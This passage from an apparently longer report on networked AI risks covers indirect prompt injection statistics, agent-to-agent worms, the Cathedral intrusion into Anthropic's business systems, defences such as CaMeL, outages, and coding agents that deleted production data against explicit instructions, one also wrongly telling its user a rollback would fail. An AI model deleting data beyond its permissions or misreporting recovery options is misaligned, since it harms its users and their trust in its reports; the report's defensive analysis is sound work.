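The best measurements of how often such attacks work come from a public competition, whose organisers published the results in 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, which covered agents that call other software, write code or operate a computer. An attack succeeded only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. Participants managed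 this 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

A rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

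If each attempt has a 0.005 probability of success, the probability that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is about 0.63. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one wording will often resist similar ones. But attackers learn from their failures, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing.

### How an attack passes from one agent to the next

One agent's output is often another agent's input, so a hostile instruction can spread between agents. For example, agent A reads a web page with hidden instructions and includes them in its report. Agent B has less reason to distrust the report than the web page, because the report comes from another agent in the same system. If B then writes to agents C and D, it may pass the instructions on to them.

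In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, an early demonstration of an AI worm, and named it after an internet worm of 1988. (A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine.) They wrote an email that made an AI email assistant carry out a harmful task, such as leaking personal data, and copy the email's text into its replies. The recipients' assistants then did the same. The worm worked in a laboratory email system with the models of that time, and is now mainly of historical interest as proof that such a worm could exist.

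*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), by Harold Triedman, Rishi Jha and Vitaly Shmatikov, measured how easily one agent can mislead another in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to specialised ones. The researchers placed hostile content on web pages and in files the agents had to read. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, the web attacks made the system run harmful code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the coordinating software. The attacks could succeed even when each agent resisted prompt injection when tested alone. An agent that accurately reports what it has read can pass on the hostile text without obeying it, and the coordinator may then act on the report.

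Matteo Lupinacci and colleagues at the University of Calabria compared three ways of delivering the same harmful request in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025). In the first version of the study, 7 of 17 models complied when the request came directly, 9 when it was in a document that the model retrieved, and 14 when it came from another agent. This suggests that models comply too readily with requests from other agents. In a revised version with 18 models, 17 complied with the direct request, 15 with the retrieved one and 18 with the one from another agent. The gaps were much smaller, which shows how far such results depend on the details of the test.

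Whether an attack spreads or dies out depends on how many new victims each compromised agent produces. If an agent passes the text to k others and each falls for it with probability p, it produces k × p new victims on average. Above 1 the attack tends to grow, and below 1 it tends to fade. An agent that writes to 20 others would produce 0.1 new victims at the lowest success rate in the 2026 competition and 1.7 at the highest. At 1.7, a single victim would lead to about 200 new ones in the tenth round alone. This estimate is rough, because the competition's participants could adjust each attack to its target, while a worm has to work on unfamiliar targets. But it shows that a fairly small improvement in resistance can stop an epidemic, and so can a limit on how many others an agent may contact.

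### The entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, Cathedral, a months-old security company founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into internal systems at Anthropic. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) identifies third-party software as the way in. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that Cathedral worked under a programme through which Anthropic lets outsiders test its systems and report what they find.

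凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the Washington Post's report, gives the fullest account of both positions. The AI startup Cathedral says its agents took less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems through commercial software that Anthropic and many other companies use for administration and sales. It says the agents reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and internal chat messages about advanced models. Cathedral concluded that ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations, and said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

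Anthropic confirmed the break-in but said it was limited to parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, as well as basic user account records. The company said Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Anthropic's models, the code of its AI systems or model weights (the learned values that make up a model). It also said Cathedral had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed before turning to the outside products. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access the same day. The company accused Cathedral of exaggerating the break-in's importance for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done.

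The two accounts of the timing may be compatible if the 12 hours cover only the route that worked. Both sides have an interest in how the public sees the event. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors value it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic has customers to reassure. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because, as Chowdhary notes, nobody has named the software or the flaws. Alex Stamos, a security executive who read Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's request, told the paper that the problem was real and serious. According to 凤凰网, Stamos also thinks that outside applications connected to company systems are a problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

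The case supports the 2016 scenarios' concern about shared services. It also shows that a company's data can be insecure even when its AI model is secure. The conference's rows on hacking mention robots and the cloud behind them, and an analyst who checked only those would have overlooked the personnel software.

### What tests show about the main defences

**Least privilege** means giving each program or agent only the access that its current task requires. For example, an agent that sorts invoices may read them but cannot send email or delete files. Kok Tin Gan, head of the security firm NyxLab, told Fortune (2026) that security increasingly depends on deciding what authority agents have and which of their actions need approval. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the danger of data theft is greatest when one agent can see private data, read content from strangers and send messages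 out, so removing any one of these abilities blocks the usual attack.

*Progent* (2025), by Tianneng Shi and colleagues, describes a system that checks each of an agent's actions against written rules before allowing it. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks with hidden attacks, the system cut the attackers' success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%. But someone has to write suitable rules, and an agent whose job requires broad access will still have it. Strict limits can also lead people to bypass them. In Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, warns that when security teams refuse requests for agents, employees connect them anyway, where nobody can monitor them.

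**Separating trusted from untrusted input** addresses prompt injection directly. The simpler methods mark outside text so that the model can recognise it. Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2024 that their version, spotlighting, reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, including spotlighting. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. Testing a defence only against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that it works.

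A stricter method builds the separation into the software around the model. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted content but cannot use any tools or change the plan. The system also tracks where each piece of data came from, and can stop an agent from sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's email. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for a system without any defence. The design is better suited to tasks that the system can plan in advance than to open-ended research in which each page determines the next step. Hostile text can still corrupt an answer, for instance by making a summary false.

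**Signed updates** protect the software supply chain. The maker attaches a digital signature to each update, and the device installs only updates with a valid signature. This is a good defence against an outsider who sends robots a false update, as in the conference's scenario of hijacked firmware. It doesn't protect against an attacker who changes the software before it is signed, because a signature verifies only who sent the software. In 2020, attackers got into the systems that the US company SolarWinds used to build its network-management software, and added their code before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the malicious update. Signed updates alone would not have closed the Unitree flaw either, because the attacker came in through the Wi-Fi set-up.

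### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

AI makes attacks cheaper, but it also finds and repairs the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Smith (2025) reports Anthropic's warning that groups with little experience or money may now be able to carry out large attacks, because agents can do the work of teams of skilled hackers. Anthropic had just reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations.

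The same abilities can also help defenders. According to Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*, a model can write a repair, test whether it blocks the attack and check that it breaks nothing else. A competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA offers more independent evidence. In its final round in August 2025, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had hidden 70 flaws. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Defenders also have the advantage that they can search their own code before releasing it.

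A repair helps only after someone installs it. Alt Security's unanswered reports show that finding flaws can already outpace fixing them, and a home robot may go much longer without an update than a web service. IANS Research's *Anthropic’s AI Models Hacked Three Organizations During Testing* (2026) argues that agents mainly speed up the use of existing weaknesses. The firm therefore recommends that companies close exposed services, control accounts and secure their suppliers before buying AI-specific defences. That advice fits the Anthropic and Unitree cases well but is less suited to prompt injection, because that weakness lies in how the model reads text and not in faulty code that can be repaired.

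## Network outages, data loss and the spread of failures

Networked AI can also fail without being attacked, because a message arrives late or not at all. In one of the 2016 scenarios, a delay or outage makes a robot stop or behave unexpectedly. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 placed this scenario at stage 1 and rated it as highly likely, with medium damage. The members wanted somebody to find out what the robot would do if each part of the network slowed down or stopped.

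The effect of a network delay or outage on a robot depends on the robot's design. Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres a second and a distant server sends its braking commands. If a command arrives two seconds late, the robot travels three metres too far. The maker could have the robot brake whenever it has received nothing from the server for half a second, but it would then also stop at every short gap in mobile coverage, perhaps on a tram line.

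### The availability of a chain of services

Engineers measure reliability partly by availability, the share of time that a service works. A service with 99.9% availability is down for 0.001 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 8.8 hours. If a robot needs n services at the same time and they fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ.

If a chain of ten services has 99.9% availability at each link, its overall availability A is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.990. The chain is down for about 87 hours a year, even though every supplier delivers the 99.9% it promised. A home robot could realistically depend on ten services, including a router, an internet provider, a cloud host, a login service, speech recognition, a language model and several databases.

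A backup has the opposite effect. If either of two independent services is enough, the robot loses service only when both fail. Availability is then 1 − 0.001² = 0.999999, or about 32 seconds of downtime a year. But if a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cause that stops both, such as a power cut in the building they share, the pair is down for about 53 minutes a year, a hundred times as long. Shared causes do less harm in a chain, because the services' outages overlap. If all ten services always failed at the same moments, the chain would be down for only 8.8 hours a year.

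A yearly figure also doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. The same 8.8 hours could mean 86 seconds every day or one lost working day, and it could fall on a quiet night or in the hours after an earthquake. Some outages are permanent, as in another 2016 scenario, where the company behind a robot dog's singing goes bankrupt, the dog falls silent, and the shock harms its elderly owner's health.

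### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed. Many of the driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the road.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks when its fleet was much smaller.

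In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some lights were out from noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and cars waited at junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic.

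The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. This conflicts with the figure of 829 cars, probably because the summary counts stops as cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals does fit, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

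A simple queue shows how the delays could grow so quickly. Suppose that remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a blackout raises the number they receive to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. These figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for each car.

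Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because asking for help was a sensible precaution for each car, but Waymo had not prepared for hundreds of cars asking at once. A comment published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote workers who deal with each car separately may not be able to clear such a jam, because one car has to move before another can.

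Participants in the 2016 conference had imagined a similar jam in an accident scenario, which they rated as unlikely but very damaging. In that scenario, self-driving cars paralyse traffic by sharing false information or amplifying one another's reactions. A shortage of answers was enough to cause the jam in San Francisco.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask remote staff for help less often. These changes should help in another power cut, but would help less in an earthquake that left the cars with no connection to those staff.

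### Four kinds of harm to data

Network failures can also harm the data that AI systems use. The table below shows four kinds of harm, using the example of a care robot that keeps a list of a patient's medicines.

| Harm | What happens to the list | Whether a backup helps |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | An outsider reads it | No, because the outsider still has the information |
| Deletion | Someone or something erases it | Yes, if the backup survives |
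| Corruption | It shows the wrong dose | Only if someone notices while a correct copy still exists |
| Unavailability | It is intact, but the robot cannot reach it | Yes, if the robot can reach the backup |

Corruption may be the most dangerous of these for the patient, because a robot will carry on as usual with a wrong list, whereas it can stop and call a nurse if it has no list.

ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 had listed data loss in the cloud as a risk, but its eight functional scenarios mention only leaks. None of them describes an AI system that deletes data by itself while trying to do its job. The omission is understandable because few AI systems in 2016 could give commands to a company's database, but agents now do so routinely.

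### Data deleted by AI agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a program with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. It could do so because Replit did not automatically separate that database from the one used for development.

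The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but LatestLY quotes a post in which Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide described rollback as covering databases. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company separated the two kinds of database, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

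A better-documented case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud host, Railway. That volume held the production database. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user explicitly asked for them.

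Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* lists three weaknesses. The agent had an access token with broad permissions extending beyond the staging environment. Railway's programming interface let a single command erase a volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so the command erased both within nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

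Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that its website and other tools for people already made destructive actions hard to do by accident and easy to undo. A person who deleted a project there had 48 hours to undo it. Agents tend to use the programming interface instead, and Railway has now extended the delay to cover more deletions.

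Individual users have had similar accidents. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that on 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered them because the storage service Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach. In September, a Claude agent told to change only a test copy of a project deleted about 48,000 of the real files in 103 seconds. The agent misjudged where the test copy ended because of a directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another.

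Reports of a Swedish case are less detailed. Landymore (2026) writes in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent reportedly erased the final cut of a reality competition. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of work. The broadcaster postponed the premiere.

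In the Replit, PocketOS and test copy cases, the agent had instructions that should have prevented the deletion. The damage was limited because the agent had not destroyed every version of the data. An instruction only makes a deletion less likely, whereas an agent without permission to erase the backups cannot erase them by mistake.

Nobody knows how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a reason to look for such cases. Its count also can't be converted into a probability without knowing how many tasks agents complete safely. In a 2016-style table, a rating of "large" for the damage could be justified, but any rating for likelihood would be a guess.

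### How one failure causes others

The other main finding of the 2016 analysis, besides the early arrival of loss of control, was that failures can spread from one robot or AI system to others. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 did not estimate how far they might spread, but a simple model can give a rough answer.

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. (The estimate for hostile text passing between agents used the same idea.) One initial failure causes R others, these cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the initial failure, is

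1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

If each failure causes an average of R further failures, the expected total from one initial failure, including the first, is 2 at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. Small reductions in R matter most when R is close to 1. Reducing it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total to 5, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 makes almost no difference. If R is above 1, the calculated total grows without limit, and failures can spread through the whole network.

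Individual chains differ widely from this average. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.9 (the usual assumption for independent events), about 41% of initial failures cause no others. Just under 2% lead to a total of 100 or more failures. With R at 1.5, about 42% of chains still die out by themselves. A network that has had several small, harmless failures may therefore still be capable of a very large one.

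The formula can be badly wrong when some systems have far more dependents than others. Imagine 1,000 systems, one of which is a cloud service that the other 999 depend on, while nothing depends on those 999. Averaged over all the systems, R is 0.999, so the formula gives an expected total of 1,000 failures. But a failure that begins at a randomly chosen system has a 99.9% chance of stopping there and a 0.1% chance of taking down all 1,000, so the true average is about 2. An operator of this network should protect the cloud service and can largely ignore R.

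R can also change while failures are spreading. Suppose ten servers share their work equally and each runs at 80% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine rise to 89%, and if a second fails, the remaining eight reach 100%. A third failure would push the last seven to 114%, and all of them might then fail. An estimate of R based on the first two failures would have been zero. Staff can also lower R during an incident by disconnecting the affected systems, if they notice in time.

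### Failures with a common cause

Many systems can fail together even if none of them passes anything to another. On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers that ran its Falcon software. About 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, under 1% of all Windows devices, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports serious disruption at hospitals and airlines. The computers crashed because they had all received the same file. None had infected another, so R between them was zero and a model of spread would have given no warning.

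CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between a new kind of detection rule, which had 21 fields, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values. The earliest rules and CrowdStrike's tests had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts any value, so the software never looked for the missing one. A rule in the July file required a specific value in that field, so the software tried to read past the end of its list. Because the software runs in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer.

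CrowdStrike's faulty file was available for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it did not repair computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of them to come back online. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages. If it had first sent this one to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

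Falcon uses AI models to detect threats, but the faulty file was separate from them. An outage at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, involved AI more directly. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or an automated program. The model depends on a "feature file", which lists the characteristics it uses, and Cloudflare sends a new version of the file to its whole network every few minutes.

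Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage on 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions, which caused many features to appear more than once in a file its software used. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the 200-feature limit, so the software crashed and visitors to many websites saw error pages. Traffic was largely back to normal after about three hours, and all services had recovered by 17:06 UTC.

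Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, sometimes correctly and sometimes not, so the network kept recovering and failing again. By coincidence, the company's status page, which another company hosted, went down at the same time.

Some customers still used an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero, marking all traffic as automated. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots would have turned away real visitors. This failure was harder for an automatic alarm to catch than a crash, since the system was still producing scores.

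The outage also spread to services that depended on the failed software. Most customers could not log in to the control panel for their own websites. After engineers corrected the file, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the panel again for almost an hour. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring firm, observes that a shared dependency like this becomes visible only when it fails.

On 5 December, Cloudflare had another outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare found that each outage had started with a settings change that reached its whole network within seconds. The company had valued this speed because attackers change their methods quickly. The December change was a response to a newly discovered weakness in widely used software. By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most such changes gradually. If its machines receive a file they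 cannot read, they now keep using the previous one.

Physical location can also be a common cause of failures. The *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2025) notes that about 90% of the country's data centres, measured by area, were in the Kanto and Kansai regions in 2023. The undersea cables that carry international traffic come ashore at only a few places. Two AI services from competing companies may look like independent backups but depend on the same power supply or cable.

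### Whether shared AI models fail together

A model that many companies use is a common dependency, like Cloudflare's file. If its provider has an outage, every agent that relies on the model stops. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. ChatGPT and programs built on OpenAI's models had problems for much of the day.

Switching to another provider helps with an outage but may not help with mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random from three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the more accurate models also tended to make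 the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that AI models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. This matters for systems in which one agent checks another's work. Suppose a coding agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of its tasks, and a reviewing agent generally misses 10% of serious mistakes. A mistake gets through in 1% of tasks if the two agents' errors are independent, but in 5% if the reviewer shares the coding agent's blind spots and misses half of its mistakes.

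Both studies used models that have since been replaced and relied largely on test questions. Neither measured how often agents from different companies fail at the same moment in real use, which would be the most direct evidence. Still, the results are a good reason not to multiply two models' error rates as if they were independent. A simpler check may add more protection than another model. For instance, a short program that blocks any command to delete more than 100 files could have its own faults, but they are unlikely to match the agent's.

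## Unintended interactions among AI components

AI systems can also cause harm together when no part has broken and no message is late. This happens in two of the 2016 scenarios. In one, a robot's modules link up in unplanned ways. In the other, self-driving cars bring traffic to a halt by misleading one another or overreacting. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 expected both from stage 2 and rated them unlikely but very damaging.

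AI components can interact harmfully even when each works as its maker intended. In a hypothetical example, a care robot opens a window because the air in a patient's room is stale, then goes to fetch medicine. The burglar alarm treats the open window as a break-in and locks the inside doors, so the robot cannot get back to the patient.

Adaptive cruise control in ordinary cars changes a car's speed to keep its distance from the car in front, and these reactions can grow from car to car. If each car in a line brakes 10% harder than the one ahead, gentle braking of 1 m/s² becomes 2.6 m/s² ten cars back, and cars behind that may have to stop. George Gunter and colleagues tested seven car models from 2018 in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (2019) and found that all seven amplified changes in the speed of the car ahead.

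Those cars reacted only to their own sensors and exchanged no data. A mild form of the traffic scenario, in which the cars' reactions add up to a jam, therefore seems more likely than the conference's rating suggests. Connecting the cars could reduce the problem, because a car that receives data from far ahead can slow down earlier and more gently. But the connection could also deliver a false report to every car at once.

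### Three kinds of conflict in mobile networks

Some of the best measurements of AI controllers working against each other come from mobile phone networks. O-RAN is a set of open standards that lets an operator combine radio equipment and software from different suppliers. The software includes xApps, control programs that adjust the network every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Many use AI, and each has its own goal, such as saving energy or raising download speeds.

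Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, set out the three kinds of conflict that the O-RAN Alliance, the body behind the standards, distinguishes:

- In a **direct conflict**, two apps control the same setting. One raises a base station's transmission power to improve coverage, and the other lowers it to save energy.
- In an **indirect conflict**, the apps control different settings that affect the same outcome, and engineers can observe the connection. For example, one app tilts an antenna while another changes the rules for handing phones over to the next cell. Both move the boundary between the cells.
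- In an **implicit conflict**, the apps also control different settings, but nobody can observe the connection between them.

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) gives an example of an implicit conflict. A load-balancing app transfers users from a crowded cell to its neighbours. An energy-saving app, which has no information about the transfer, reduces the neighbours' transmission power. The transferred users get a weak signal, and more of their handovers fail.

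A conflict is implicit when it arises from a connection that engineers do not know about, and becomes indirect once they have discovered and recorded that connection. The unplanned links in the 2016 scenario are implicit in this sense. Their likelihood is hard to rate because engineers cannot count connections they have not found.

Brach del Prever and colleagues measured a direct conflict between two apps on a test network. An app designed to maximise speed gave users a median of about 4 megabits per second when it ran alone. An energy-saving app running alone used only about 5 of the 50 available blocks of radio capacity. When both ran together, the allocation swung back and forth. Speed fell by about half compared with the first app alone, and the network used more capacity than with the energy-saving app alone. In another of their experiments, users lost 16% of their speed even though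 the apps had similar goals.

*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that two opposed apps can produce swings if both act once a second. If one acts every 0.1 seconds and the other every 5 seconds, the faster one largely prevails. Two apps that worked acceptably together could therefore start to conflict if an engineer changed only how often one of them acts.

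### How well software can detect and resolve conflicts

Direct conflicts are the easiest to detect, because software can compare the commands before they reach the radio. Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, using a small 5G network with five phones. One app divided the capacity among three groups of users and never gave a group more than 39%. Another app guaranteed one phone in each group 40% of the total. Each guarantee therefore exceeded its group's share, which the researchers counted as a direct conflict. The guarantees also totalled 120% of the capacity, which they counted as an indirect conflict.

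The detector logged 147 direct and 49 indirect conflicts in 17 minutes, matching the three-to-one ratio implied by the set-up. It also logged 11 possible implicit conflicts, in which a group's share changed at least four times within a short period. Sinha and colleagues could not establish whether the apps or ordinary changes in traffic had caused these. They also did not measure how any of the conflicts affected phone users. The experiment shows that software can detect conflicts that engineers have already defined, but that it is much less helpful for finding hidden connections.

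Another difficulty is the number of combinations to check. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz estimate that 20 apps that each adjust 5 shared settings produce about 10,000 combinations in every control interval. Counting each pair of apps once reduces this to 4,750, but a single cell can have more than 2,000 settings. The AI models they trained to classify conflicts were 3.2 times as fast as fixed rules and almost perfectly accurate. However, the study relied heavily on artificial conflicts whose type was known in advance, so accuracy may be lower for kinds of conflict that nobody has described.

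After detecting a conflict, the network has to resolve it. The simplest rule is to give one app priority, reject the other's commands and block it for a while. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps*, simulated this rule with an app that balances load between cells and an app that prevents unnecessary handovers, such as "ping-pong" handovers, in which a phone moves to another cell and straight back.

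| Measure | No conflict management | Priority for load balancing | Priority for handover control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user satisfaction with speed | 63.3% | 63.0% | 65.5% |
| Blocked calls | 547 | 508 | 542 |
| Failed radio links | 204 | 217 | 204 |
| Ping-pong handovers | 3,371 | 3,476 | 3,273 |

Giving priority to handover control improved most measures. Giving priority to load balancing reduced the number of blocked calls but made the other three measures slightly worse. Each column covers only 200 seconds of simulated time, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, an operator who adds a priority rule without testing both orders could make the network worse.

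*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) tests a more flexible rule for the conflict over transmission power. The software predicts how strong the weakest signal in the cell will be if both commands go ahead, and adds a margin of error based on its past mistakes. If the signal would be strong enough even at the low end of that margin, both commands go through. If it would be too weak even at the high end, the software limits the power cut. Otherwise, it delays the cut for up to two control cycles while it waits for new measurements.

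The researchers simulated 13 base stations and 117 phones and repeated each test 20 times. Throughput was 68.4 megabits per second without conflict management, 76.8 when the coverage app always had priority, and 80.2 with the new rule, which also used the least energy. The share of decisions at which the weakest signal was below the operator's minimum fell from 92.8% without conflict management to 78.5% with coverage priority and 58.2% with the new rule. In 30 cases, the signal would have remained too weak even if the software had blocked every power cut, so poor coverage evidently also had causes that managing conflicts between the two apps could not remove.

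### Feedback between two controllers

The swings in these networks are a form of feedback, in which each controller reacts to the other's last action. Suppose that controller A answers a change by controller B with a change a times as large, and B answers A's changes with a change b times as large. If A makes a change of 1 unit, B responds with b units and A then responds with ab units. After n rounds, the disturbance is

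(ab)ⁿ.

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, then ab is 0.72. The disturbance dies out, and after ten rounds only about 4% of it is left. Suppose A's maker then releases an update that makes A respond more strongly, raising a to 1.5 and ab to 1.2. After ten rounds, the disturbance is now about six times as large as at the start. B's maker would not find the problem by testing B, because b is still 0.8, and A's maker would have to know b to see the danger.

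Feedback can amplify a lasting disturbance even when ab is below 1, because the responses add up as spreading failures do. At 0.72, the total settles at 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6, times the original disturbance. A lasting drop in signal strength could therefore produce a reaction more than three times its size, even though the two controllers are stable in the sense that the effect stops growing. If one controller responds in the opposite direction to the other's change, ab is negative and the setting swings up and down. The swings shrink if ab is between −1 and 0 and grow if it is below −1.

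In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a case of such growth on Amazon, where two booksellers were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. One seller repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Multiplying the two factors gives about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% in each round, and the higher one reached $23.7 million before someone intervened. Both rules were reasonable against a competitor with a fixed price. The rules probably didn't require AI, and an upper limit in either program would have stopped the rise.

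Physical systems usually have such limits, since a transmitter has a maximum power and a car has a maximum braking force. The formula therefore describes the start of a runaway better than its end. It also assumes that a and b stay the same, but a controller that learns may change its response after each round.

### Two automated processes that collided

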